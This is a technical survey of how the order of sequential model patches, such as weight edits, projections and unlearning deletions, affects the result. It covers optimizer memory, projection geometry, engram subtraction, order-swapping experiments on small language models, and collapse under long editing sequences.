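The calculation so far assumes that each step depends only on the current weights, but common training algorithms such as AdamW also use running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that these averages can make the difference between orders proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, which is much larger when $\eta$ is small.

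For example, suppose each step moves the weights by $\eta$ times an average that is 90% the old average and 10% the new gradient. After one step for A and then one for B, A's gradient has a total coefficient of 0.19 (0.10 from the first step and 0.09 from the second), while B's has 0.10. Reversing the order swaps these coefficients, so the endpoints differ by $0.09\,\eta\,(g_B-g_A)$ even if neither loss has any curvature. In Sweeney's measurements, halving the step size cut the variance between orders by a factor of about 16 for plain gradient descent, but only about 4 with a running average of this kind.

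This applies when both patches are trained in one continuous run. If the engineers reset the optimizer's state before each patch, the terms in $\eta$ cancel again.

### Removing two overlapping directions

Some patches change a model in one large step, so a small-step approximation may not work for them. But there is a simple, exact rule for when patches that remove a direction from the activations commute.

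Suppose an activation is $x=(1,1)$ and two directions of length 1 are $r_1=(1,0)$ and $r_2=(0.6,0.8)$, which overlap because their dot product is 0.6. Removing $r_1$ subtracts $(x\cdot r_1)r_1=(1,0)$ and leaves $(0,1)$. This still has a component of 0.8 along $r_2$, so removing $r_2$ subtracts $0.8\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.48,0.64)$ and leaves $(-0.48,0.36)$.

In the reverse order, $x$ has a component of 1.4 along $r_2$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.16,-0.12)$, and removing $r_1$ then leaves $(0,-0.12)$.

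| Removal | Result | Left along $r_1$ | Left along $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$, then $r_2$ | $(-0.48,\,0.36)$ | $-0.48$ | 0 |
| $r_2$, then $r_1$ | $(0,\,-0.12)$ | 0 | $-0.096$ |
| Both jointly | $(0,\,0)$ | 0 | 0 |

Each removal works when it is made, but in either order the second removal restores part of the first direction. If $r_1$ is removed first, no component along it remains. But $r_2$ partly points along $r_1$, so subtracting a multiple of $r_2$ brings back a component along $r_1$. This component has a negative sign, but later layers can still use it. An agent that obeys the Inclusion postulate can't regain a belief by giving up another, so removing a direction isn't a contraction in the logical sense.

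Joint removal avoids the problem by removing everything in the plane that contains $r_1$ and $r_2$. In this example the plane is the whole space, so nothing is left.

The gradient formula gives the same difference. If patch A's loss is $\frac12(x\cdot r_1)^2$, patch B's is $\frac12(x\cdot r_2)^2$ and the step size is 1, a gradient step on $x$ for either loss is exactly a removal. The bracket is then $(0.36,0.48)-(0.84,0)=(-0.48,0.48)$, which is the first result in the table minus the second. The formula is exact here because the losses are quadratic.

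### When projections commute

Removing a direction is a *projection*, so doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Removing one direction commutes with removing another only if the two are perpendicular or lie along the same line. When a patch removes several directions at once, the projections commute exactly when every *principal angle* between the spans of the two sets of directions is 0° or 90°. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one span and any direction in the other. Each later one is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

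For projections, this rule also determines preservation and batch equivalence. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the two removals. If A's removal always survives B's, applying $P_A$ again at the end changes nothing, so $P_BP_A=P_AP_BP_A$. Transposing a product of these projections reverses its order, which leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The left-hand side must therefore be unchanged too, so $P_BP_A=P_AP_B$. Conversely, if the removals commute, both survive and the result is the joint removal. If they don't commute, each order fails to preserve the earlier removal for some activations.

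The same arithmetic describes a simple form of model editing. Suppose a linear model has weights $w=(1,1)$ and outputs $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. The smallest change to the weights that makes the output zero on $r_1$ is to subtract $(w\cdot r_1)r_1$, as before. Setting the output to zero on $r_1$ and then on $r_2$ gives weights of $(-0.48,0.36)$, so the second edit changes the output on $r_1$ from 0 to $-0.48$.

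*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko et al., 2022) proves the corresponding theorem for linear models that learn one task after another. Each task is a set of inputs with required outputs. If the model has more weights than a task needs, training it fully by gradient descent makes a minimum-change edit, finding the weights closest to its current ones that fit the task. The model still fits the first task after learning a second, whatever the required outputs are, exactly when every principal angle between the two sets of inputs is 0° or 90°.

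They assume that some choice of weights fits all the tasks. Without this assumption, an angle of 0° can be the worst case. For example, if one edit requires an output of 0 on some input and another requires 1 on the same input, the edit applied last determines the output.

When the tasks are compatible, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass. Suppose removing $r_1$ leaves a vector of length 1 in the plane of the two removed directions. Removing the second direction, at an angle $\theta$ to $r_1$, brings back a component along $r_1$ of size $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. This is 0.5 at 45° but about 0.09 at 5° or 85°. So two patches that remove nearly the same direction may interfere with each other less than two whose directions partly overlap.

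Repeating both patches brings the result closer to joint removal. For the directions in the table, each further round of removing $r_1$ and $r_2$ multiplies what remains by 0.36, so a few rounds are enough. If the directions were only 5° apart, reducing the remainder to a tenth would take about 300 rounds.

### Changes computed in advance

Patches commute trivially if engineers compute every change on the original model and then add them up. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are fixed lists of numbers and $w$ is the original weights, then $w+\Delta_A+\Delta_B$ is the same in either order. Weight merging, in which developers add together changes from separately trained models, is order-independent for this reason.

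The patches no longer commute when engineers compute $\Delta_B$ on a model that already has patch A, because $\Delta_B$ then depends on $\Delta_A$. In the two-direction example, removing $r_2$ changes the original vector by $(-0.84,-1.12)$, but if $r_1$ has already been removed, the change is $(-0.48,-0.64)$.

But order-independence doesn't make the result any good. Adding the two changes computed on the original vector gives

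$$(1,1)+(-1,0)+(-0.84,-1.12)=(-0.84,-0.12)$$

This leaves $-0.84$ along $r_1$ and $-0.6$ along $r_2$, which is worse than either sequence. The sum removes the overlap twice, whereas in a sequence the later patch is computed from weights that the earlier one has already changed.

In a neural network, the effect of two weight changes added together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko fine-tuned models briefly on two tasks separately and added the two weight changes. The resulting change in activations differed from the sum of the two separate activation changes by 7% to 35%, depending on the model. When they scaled both weight changes down to 30% of their size or less, the difference stayed below 15% in every model.

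### Longer sequences

With more than two patches, small interactions between neighbours can build up. In one example, ten removals act in turn on the vector $x=(1,0)$ in a plane. The first removes the vertical direction, which leaves $x$ unchanged. Each later removal takes out a direction turned 10° further, so the tenth removes the horizontal. In this order, each removal after the first turns $x$ by 10° and shortens it by only 1.5%. As a result, $x$ ends up vertical, with 87% of its original length, even though the first removal took out the vertical direction. If the tenth removal had come second, $x$ would have become zero and stayed there.

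Evron and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a linear model can forget almost everything about its earlier tasks if it learns each task once in an unlucky order. They also show that forgetting falls towards zero if the tasks keep repeating, either in a fixed cycle or at random.

In the unlucky order, each removal is very similar to the one before. Other work on linear models also favours separating similar tasks. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) finds that with equal numbers of two kinds of task, the best order alternates between them. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) describes earlier image-classification experiments in which placing the most dissimilar tasks next to each other worked better than random orders. It also worked better than placing similar tasks next to each other,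 which the experimenters had expected to be best.

### Choosing among all the orders

Sometimes a developer has several requests waiting and can choose the order. Eight requests have 40,320 possible orders, and fifteen have more than a trillion. Wang and colleagues give each order $\pi$ a score,

$$J(\pi)=\lVert\Phi(w_\pi)-z_R\rVert^2$$

where $w_\pi$ is the final model, $\Phi$ measures its weights or outputs, and $z_R$ is the same measurement for a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. The best order has the lowest score, and the question is whether the developer can find it without trying them all.

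In a simple model, each request $i$ changes the weights from $w$ to $Mw+b_i$, where the matrix $M$ is the same for every request. Applying request A and then request B gives a result that differs from the reverse order by $(I-M)(b_B-b_A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $M=I$, each request adds a fixed change to the weights, and all orders give the same result. If $M$ shrinks the weights, later requests have more effect on the result.

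One of the two shortcuts they identify, *position additivity*, applies when the score is a sum of penalties, one per request, each depending only on that request's place in the queue. The developer can then find the best order with a standard fast algorithm for assigning people to jobs. If the penalties also vary with position in the same way and differ only in strength, the developer can sort the requests by that strength. Position additivity fails when requests interact. Even in the simple model, where the contributions add up in the weights, squaring the distance produces a term for each pair of requests, though these terms vanish if the $b_i$ are perpendicular and $M$ shrinks all directions equally.

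The other shortcut is to consider only the most recent requests. It works when the updates *contract*, meaning that each one multiplies the distance between any two models by at most some $\rho<1$. With $\rho=0.5$, five more requests reduce any difference between the models produced by two histories to at most about 3% of its size. A developer who searches over the last $L$ requests and ignores the order of the rest makes an error that shrinks like $\rho^L$. Wang and colleagues improve this to $\rho^{2L}$ by fixing the last $L$ requests and then giving the earlier ones separate position costs. But contraction has a drawback for preservation because, in the simple model, it shrinks an early request's own contribution along with the effects of its order.

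Neither shortcut implies the other. Finding the exact best order can be very hard. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether any order reaches a given score is NP-complete, so no fast method works for all cases unless thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard also have fast methods. This holds even when every request is a single small gradient step on a bowl-shaped loss. The proof starts with the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It creates two opposite requests for each number, sized so that they are next to each other in the best orders. Whichever comes first determines the number's group. In this construction, the contraction weakens as the list grows, and nobody knows whether the problem stays hard when $\rho$ remains well below 1.

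### Experiments on deletion order

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcuts on image and text classifiers. In the simpler tests, they trained only a final layer on top of fixed features. In the more realistic ones, they deleted groups of classes from a whole ResNet-18 image network trained on CIFAR-100. They used two unlearning methods with 12 steps per request. NegGrad+ combines ordinary training on the retained images with a small amount of gradient ascent on the forgotten ones. SalUn trains only the half of the weights most sensitive to the forgotten images, using random labels for those images.

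Each set of four requests was run in all 24 orders. The table gives median results. An error below 1 guarantees that the shortcut picks a better order than average.

| Setting | Sets of requests | How far the best order beats the average | Error using position costs | Error using only the last two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only (ridge regression) | 45 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Whole network, NegGrad+ | 10 | 9.3% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
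| Whole network, SalUn | 10 | 8.5% | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Order mattered much more in the whole networks, and the order of the latest requests mattered most. In one comparison, the researchers deleted two groups in both orders and then made the same two further deletions in each model. Afterward, only 6.9% of the original difference in score between the two models remained with NegGrad+, and 10.2% with SalUn.

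To check that contraction was responsible, they used an update rule for the final layer that let them set $\rho$ directly. As they lowered it from 0.9 to 0.25, the error from considering only the last two requests fell from 0.49 to 0.04.

The shortcuts also worked on longer queues, at least when only the final layer was trained. With eight requests, the researchers ran eight orders, fitted a sorting rule and found the true best of all 40,320 orders in each of three tests. Results in whole networks were mixed. The researchers fitted the shortcuts to 112 orders and then ran the recommended orders, which ranked anywhere from 1st to 46th against a pool of 448.

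The score mostly reflects how well the model keeps its other abilities. Across the 24 orders, accuracy varied by about 2 percentage points on the retained classes and about 5 on the deleted classes, but the score was only weakly related to accuracy on the deleted classes. The deletions were also far from complete. Accuracy on the deleted classes fell from about 90% to about 70% with NegGrad+ and 74% with SalUn, while a retrained model had 0% accuracy on them. The effect of order might be larger or smaller for patches that remove more.

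Chance also affected the ranking. When the researchers repeated three of the NegGrad+ experiments with new random draws, the same order came out best in only one of them. *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) shows that even the order of examples within a single unlearning run affects how much a model forgets and retains. Wang and colleagues applied a rule from this paper, ordering their requests by the model's uncertainty. The resulting order typically ranked 15th out of 24, although the rule was designed for a different goal.

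Combining the requests worked much better than reordering them. For each of the same ten sets of requests, one joint NegGrad+ update with the same total of 48 steps scored lower than the best sequential order, typically by 38%.

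## What happens when the same patches are made in a different order?

The most direct way to test whether order matters is to make the same changes to copies of one model in different orders and compare the results. Researchers have done this by deleting facts, editing answers and deleting images. The test with deleted facts is the most detailed, and was a response to a June 2026 conjecture that order shouldn't matter.

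### Deleting a concept by subtraction

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory in the brain an *engram*. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the counterpart in a trained network, the part of the weights responsible for one concept. Adding this part to a blank network should supply the concept, and subtracting it from the trained network should remove the concept. This part should also reproduce the trained network's internal response to the concept and do nothing on other inputs.

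They find it one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on examples of the concept and on other examples, and record the inputs that reach the layer.
2. For each set of examples, compute a matrix that measures how strongly the inputs point in each direction. Call it $\Sigma^+$ for the concept and $\Sigma^-$ for everything else.
3. Multiply the layer's weights $W$ by the concept's share of the total to get the engram:

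$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

4. Subtract $\alpha W^+$ from the weights, where $\alpha$ is the edit strength.

The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which acts like division even when a matrix has no inverse. If a layer had only one input direction and the concept supplied 80% of the input strength along it, the engram would be 80% of the weight. In a full layer, the formula mostly removes the weights' response to directions that the concept uses more than other inputs do. Applying the formula requires one pass over the examples and no training, and took about two minutes on a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters.

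To delete several concepts, Kwon and colleagues compute every engram on the original model and subtract the sum:

$$W-\alpha\,(W_A^++W_B^++\dots)$$

A sum is the same in any order, so these deletions commute for the same reason as any other changes computed in advance.

On TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can forget facts about invented authors, subtraction with $\alpha=0.6$ left less word-for-word memorisation than any of eight training-based methods. But it reduced the model's usefulness more than all but one of them, and its overall score was 0.70, compared with 0.94 for NPO. Letting the strength vary between layers raised the score to 0.82.

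Kwon and colleagues also checked whether deleting a concept harms similar ones. In an image network trained on CIFAR-100, deleting one class lowered accuracy on related classes, such as two kinds of tree, by 0.8 percentage points on average, but barely lowered it on unrelated classes.

In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues conjecture that adding and subtracting engrams can take a model from any of the $2^n$ combinations of known and unknown concepts to any other, where $n$ is the number of concepts. They picture these states as a "commutative manifold", where combining A and B leads to the same state "regardless of the learning sequence". But their experiments involved only single deletions and sums computed on one original model. They never deleted a concept, extracted the next engram from the changed model and then tried the reverse order.

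### Extracting again after each deletion

A developer who receives deletion requests over several months might do exactly that. For a layer whose inputs stay the same, we can work out how the result differs from subtracting a sum. Let $P_A$ be concept A's share of the total, so that its engram is $WP_A$, and define $P_B$ in the same way. Subtracting the sum gives

$$W(I-\alpha P_A-\alpha P_B)$$

while deleting A and then extracting and deleting B gives

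$$W(I-\alpha P_A)(I-\alpha P_B)=W(I-\alpha P_A-\alpha P_B+\alpha^2P_AP_B)$$

Compared with the sum, the sequence has an extra term, which in the reverse order is $\alpha^2P_BP_A$. Suppose the layer has one input direction, A and B each supply half the input strength, and $\alpha=0.6$. The sum leaves 40% of the weight, but either sequence leaves $0.7\times0.7$, or 49%. The two orders give the same result here because numbers commute, but matrices usually don't. Deleting A also changes the activations that reach deeper layers, and therefore changes B's engram there.

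Schessl measured these differences in July 2026 with software from Kwon and colleagues, at the strength of 0.6 they had used for TOFU. The test covered three small language models: Qwen3-0.6B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2-0.5B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The six facts were the locations of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre, the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate, the organ that makes insulin, and the creator of the Python programming language. Each fact had four sentences for extracting its engram and a separate fill-in-the-blank sentence for testing. Schessl wrote down the predictions before taking any measurements.

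In the first comparison, Schessl deleted the Eiffel Tower, Colosseum and insulin facts from two copies of each model. For the first copy, all the engrams were extracted from the original model. For the second, each engram was extracted from the model left by the previous deletion. The final weights of the two copies differed by 61–71% of the total change that the first method had made. In Qwen3, the answer about the Louvre, which neither copy was supposed to lose, had a negative log-likelihood of 2.82 nats per token in the first copy and 6.93 in the second, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 6% and 0.1%. Extracting the engrams one at a time is therefore not equivalent to extracting them as a batch, and it did more damage to this fact.

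Schessl then swapped the order of two deletions, extracting the second engram afresh each time. The pairs tested were the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre, both in Paris, and the Eiffel Tower with Python. In the table, the weight gap is the distance between the two final models divided by the size of the combined edit computed in advance. The behaviour gap is the largest difference between them on any of the six facts, in nats per token.

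| Model | Weight gap, Eiffel and Louvre | Weight gap, Eiffel and Python | Behaviour gap, Eiffel and Louvre | Behaviour gap, Eiffel and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.00 | 0.58 | 5.65 | 1.63 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.91 | 0.47 | 2.48 | 1.15 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.68 | 9.57 | 5.99 |

The order of the deletions changed the result for both pairs in every model, and the gap was always larger for the two Paris landmarks. In Qwen3, the largest gap, 5.65, was on the Colosseum's location, which neither deletion targeted.

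Changes in the activations probably explain much of this. Schessl recomputed the input matrices for the surviving facts after each deletion and found that they moved further from the originals every time, in all three models. After all three deletions in Qwen3, the difference between the Louvre matrix and its original was 1.8 times the size of the original.

### Deleted facts that partly return

In Qwen2, deleting the Eiffel Tower's location raised the negative log-likelihood of the answer from 0.05 to 8.91 nats. Deleting the Colosseum fact then lowered it to 5.21, and deleting the insulin fact lowered it to 4.85. In Qwen3, the value rose after the second deletion but fell to 9.88 after the insulin deletion, from an earlier 13.20. It hardly changed in TinyLlama, but that model had barely learned the fact to begin with.

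Schessl concludes that a deletion may pass an audit today and fail after the next edit. But the deleted answers were far from fully restored. In Qwen2, the typical probability of each answer token rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% before any deletion, so the model would still rarely give the right answer.

It's also unclear whether the model recovered the fact. The Qwen models choose among roughly 150,000 tokens, so a random guess would score about 11.9 nats, and the 13.20 in Qwen3 is worse. Damage that made the model's predictions more random would improve such a score without restoring any knowledge. This can't fully explain the 4.85 in Qwen2, which is much better than a random guess, but a model that had only regained the expectation that the answer is a famous city might do about as well. Schessl's measure tracks only the correct answer, Paris. Tracking the probabilities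 of London and Rome as well would help distinguish these explanations.

### How strong is the case against the conjecture?

Schessl doesn't dispute that a sum of engrams from the original model is the same in any order, but the experiment shows that extracting them one after another gives a different result, which depends on the order. Kwon and colleagues say that their method works only on fully trained models and doesn't suit incremental learning, so they could reply that repeated extraction falls outside its intended use. That would defend the method but not the broader conjecture, which covers the order in which a model learns concepts as well as the order in which it loses them. The Llama models that Yu and colleagues trained on the same datasets in different orders also count against the conjecture. Kwon's group hasn't replied on the discussion page for Schessl's paper on Hugging Face,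 a site for sharing models and research.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Schessl's single-author study covered three small models, six facts and one edit strength. Each model came from a single training run.

The edit strength of 0.6 also came from a different setting. Kwon and colleagues chose it for a Llama model and a dataset of about a million tokens, whereas Schessl used 34 example sentences, ten of them neutral. With so few examples of other text, the formula has little information about what to leave unchanged, which may have increased the damage to facts such as the Colosseum's location.

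Weaker edits should depend less on order. In a layer with fixed inputs, the extra term grows with $\alpha^2$ while the edit grows with $\alpha$, so at a strength of 0.1 the extra term would be a sixth as large relative to the edit as it is at 0.6. Schessl didn't test weaker edits or the version of the method that sets a different strength for each layer.

### Shuffling a hundred edits

An earlier experiment used a larger model and many more orders. Wang and Li (2024), in *LEMoE*, edited Llama 2 7B with an adaptor that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds four small networks, called experts. A router sends each question to one expert. They made ten rounds of edits, with either 10 or 100 facts in each round, and then measured the share of questions about all the edited facts that the model answered as intended. They repeated this 100 times for each round size, shuffling the facts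 each time.

The score varied by more than 20 percentage points between shuffles. With 100 facts, it ranged from about 30% to 90%. Simple forgetting can't explain this, because if the model always lost the earliest edits, whichever they were, the average would be the same after every shuffle.

But shuffling the facts also changes which ones the model learns together in a round. Wang and Li found that the score was higher when the facts within a round were similar to one another and different from those in other rounds. This finding is about grouping, since neither kind of similarity depends on the order of the rounds. Measuring the effect of order alone would have required keeping the ten groups fixed and rearranging only the rounds. Random variation in training may also have widened the range of scores.

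Their remedy also regroups the facts. A clustering algorithm sorts them by similarity, and each round takes its facts from the same cluster where possible. They combined this with a new adaptor, LEMoE, which adds an expert for each round and freezes the earlier ones. With 1,000 edits, the grouping step raised the score from 78% to 82%. This gain is much smaller than the differences between shuffles, though freezing the earlier experts had already removed one source of interference.

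### Shuffling examples within one patch

The order of training examples matters even within a single patch. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026), a workshop paper, tests this on classifiers for two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The experiments use gradient ascent to remove the same photographs with the same amount of training, and vary only their order. Sorting the photographs by the model's uncertainty, their loss or the size of their gradients pushed the result towards one extreme or the other of the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Results varied widely between random orders.

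Kumar and colleagues recommend starting with the examples the classifier is most certain about. This probably helps because gradient ascent initially pushes less hard on these examples. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability $p$, the push on that class's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.01 when $p=0.99$ but 0.5 when $p=0.5$. Starting with uncertain examples therefore makes large changes early, and all the later examples are applied to a network that has already changed a lot. In tests on image and text classifiers, starting with the most certain examples preserved more of the model's performance on the retained data than random orders did, while still forgetting effectively.

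*Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024) reports a similar experiment with groups of examples. On four datasets, applying gradient ascent to the hardest groups first worked better than starting with the easiest or removing all the groups at once. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who used a different method, got better results from a joint update. Starting with the hardest groups may be compatible with Kumar and colleagues' advice, because the two rules use different measures. An example could be hard to forget because the model is certain about it, in which case both rules would put it early.

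### Deleting images in five orders

Some methods may be more sensitive to order than others. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. These models sometimes memorise and reproduce pictures from their training data. The methods were meant to delete particular pictures while keeping the model's ability to draw their subjects.

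The researchers deleted 30 memorised pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, one at a time, in five different orders. After all 30 deletions, they generated 16 images from each deleted picture's caption. A deletion counted as a success if none of the 16 images reproduced the picture and their average quality was acceptable.

| Method | Average success | Standard deviation across the five orders |
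|---|---|---|
| SISS | 74.7% | 14.6 points |
| ReTrack | 85.3% | 9.3 points |
| New method | 90.7% | 2.8 points |

The new method adds a safeguard to ReTrack. Before and after each deletion, the system records the model's output on four noisy versions of the picture. Let $y^+$ be the output just after the deletion, $d$ the change that the deletion caused, and $y$ the output at some later point. The system then calculates

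$$m=\frac{(y-y^+)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

If $m$ is negative, later training has partly reversed the deletion, and the system adds a small correction to the next training step. It doesn't penalise movement in other directions or further movement along $d$. In this experiment, the system kept only the newest record and two older ones to save memory.

The safeguard protects earlier deletions, and it also made the results more consistent across orders. This suggests that some of the order effect came from later deletions undoing earlier ones. In a separate test on a model that generates faces, Jeong and colleagues directly observed later deletions partly reversing earlier ones, as in Schessl's experiment. With ReTrack, the average similarity between the deleted pictures and the model's reconstructions of them rose from 0.36 just after deletion to 0.48 at the end of a sequence of 50 deletions.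 With the safeguard, it rose from 0.35 to 0.44.

The differences in order sensitivity are less certain than they look in the table. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and a method that succeeds more than 90% of the time has less room to vary. In another experiment, with Stable Diffusion, the researchers deleted 48 pictures in three orders, and the standard deviations were only 4.2 points for SISS, 2.1 for ReTrack and 1.2 for the new method. On the face model, the similarity scores varied across orders by nearly the same amount with all three methods. The safeguard may reduce order effects a lot for some sets of pictures and hardly at all for others.

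### Does overlap explain the size of the effect?

These experiments differ in what they reorder and in what they measure, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

| Experiment | What changes order | What the researchers measure | Difference between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schessl | Two whole deletions | Weights and six facts | Up to 9.6 nats on one fact |
| Wang and Li | 100 or 1,000 edits, which also change groups | Share of edits that work | From about 30% to 90% with 100 edits |
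| Kumar and colleagues | Examples within one deletion | Forgetting and retention | Markedly different trade-offs |
| Jeong and colleagues | 30 whole deletions | Share of deletions that succeed | Standard deviation of 3 to 15 points |

Only Schessl compares the order effect for related and unrelated patches. In each model, order mattered more for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre than for the Eiffel Tower and Python. But Schessl tested only one pair of each kind, so something about the Louvre or Python other than relatedness could explain the difference. Wang and Li's result fits this pattern, since edits interfered less when different rounds were dissimilar, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from that of grouping.

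The size of a patch seems to matter at least as much as overlap. In Qwen2, reversing the unrelated pair changed one fact by 5.99 nats, more than reversing the related pair did in either of the other models. The same edit strength had changed Qwen2's weights about 2.4 times as much, relative to their original size. Similarity also predicted collateral damage poorly in Qwen2. Deleting the Eiffel Tower's location raised the negative log-likelihood for the Colosseum by 8.5 nats but for the Louvre by only 3.8. The gradient-ascent experiments also suggest that size matters, because sorting examples by uncertainty or gradient size controls when the large updates happen but ignores the examples' similarity.

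The kind of overlap matters too. In Spohn's theorem, the order of two removals affects what an agent ends up believing only if the removed beliefs support each other. The Eiffel Tower's location is hardly a reason to believe anything about the Louvre's, so an ideal reasoner could probably give up the two beliefs in either order. But in a network, the deletions may interfere just because sentences about the two landmarks produce similar activations. Any two English sentences will have some activations in common, which may be why even the Eiffel Tower and Python deletions didn't commute. The chatbot's dose and doctor patches are logically separate rules, but both act on medical conversations, so they could overlap heavily inside the model.

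Geometrically, two projections interfere most when the directions they remove partly overlap, and less when those directions nearly coincide. An experiment to test whether language models follow this pattern would need pairs of equal-sized patches with many different degrees of overlap. Schessl has proposed rerunning the test with the edit strength adjusted so that each model's weights move by the same relative distance, but hasn't yet done so.

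## Do earlier patches survive later ones?

Few researchers have compared two orders of the same patches, but many have applied a long series in one order, sometimes thousands of patches, and checked whether the earlier ones still worked.

An earlier patch can fail in three ways. Suppose the engineers have edited the health chatbot so that it answers a question about the maximum dose of ibuprofen with "ask a pharmacist". Several patches later, they ask the question again.

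- *The old patch stops working.* The chatbot no longer says "ask a pharmacist", though it may not give the dose either.
- *The suppressed content returns.* The chatbot states the dose, as it did before the edit.
- *General ability collapses.* The chatbot produces gibberish in reply to this question and every other.

Collapse is easy to misread because a model that can't answer anything fails editing tests but passes many unlearning tests. Editing researchers usually check whether a model gives a particular new answer, while unlearning researchers often check whether it has lost an old one.

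### Collapse after a few edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* how quickly editing could wreck the models of the time. They measured damage with *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token on ordinary text. Before editing, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of about 37, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity went above 1,000.

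A single edit with ROME, an editor that changes one layer's lookup table, was sometimes enough to make a model collapse. This happened with 21 facts in Llama 2 7B, 77 in GPT-2 XL and 85 in GPT-J, which came to 107 different facts because the lists overlapped. Yang and colleagues then made these 107 hard edits one after another, and did the same with 107 ordinary edits, using four editing methods. With the hard edits, the model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits for nearly every combination of method and model. With the ordinary edits, ROME left Llama 2's perplexity almost unchanged at 37.5, so the choice of facts can matter more than their number.

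One of the exceptions was GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. The model didn't collapse, but only 23 of the 107 hard edits took effect.

The usual check for side effects could also miss a collapse. It measures *locality*, the extent to which a model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. After one edit, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of more than 6,000.

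### A thousand edits under realistic conditions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the same group (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) questioned how researchers measured success. Many tests supplied the correct beginning of the answer while the model predicted the rest, then cut the output off at the length of the right answer. This hid many errors, such as when a model named the right physicist and then kept repeating his name. When the group let models write their own answers and stop by themselves, the success rate for single edits fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

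They then made 1,000 edits, one at a time, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. Its two columns of success rates come from different samples of questions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Success of an edit made alone | Success after 1,000 edits | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
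| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE (adds a separate memory) | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the change) | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

FT-M's success rate averaged 40.5% across the three models. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but the scores in their table give that average only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is below 3%.

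These low scores have different causes. GRACE's edits rarely worked even initially, so there was little to preserve. ROME's and MEMIT's edits worked more than half the time when made alone, but after 1,000 edits the model had lost both the edits and its other answers. FT-M kept most of its edits, but the model lost nearly everything else. A developer who tested only the patches would have chosen FT-M and missed this damage.

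In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues divided 100 edits into five batches of 20, applied them one batch at a time to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, and retested all the previous batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate fell sharply as they added more. Later batches worked less well even when first applied.

### Limiting each edit

One explanation for these failures is accumulated drift. Most editors add a change to a weight matrix, and after thousands of edits the matrix may be far from the one that training produced. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, tracked two signs of this drift. The matrix's norm (the overall size of its entries) and its *condition number* (the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any input it doesn't send to zero) both rose steeply under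 ROME and MEMIT.

Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix by a rotation (or a reflection) instead of adding to it. This changes neither the norm nor the condition number, however many edits there are. To choose the rotation $R$ for a matrix $W$, the editor minimises

$$\lambda\lVert RWK_0-WK_0\rVert^2+\lVert RWK_E-V_E\rVert^2$$

Here $K_0$ contains keys whose values should stay the same, $K_E$ contains the keys to edit, $V_E$ contains their new values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no training run.

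Xu and colleagues made 4,000 edits in sequence and then tested all of them. The table shows the share that still worked.

| Method | Limit on each edit | Llama 3 8B, facts | Qwen2.5 7B, facts | Llama 3 8B, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | No special limit for sequences | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RECT | Changes only some of the weights | 57% | 62% | 35% |
| PRUNE | Restrains the condition number | 79% | 81% | 63% |
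| AlphaEdit | Leaves the outputs for a set of old keys unchanged | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| MOSE | Only rotates the matrix | 99% | 100% | 79% |

Models edited with MOSE kept about 96% of their original performance across several general tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. This is much better than the methods of 2024, and it suggests that long sequences of edits don't have to make a model collapse.

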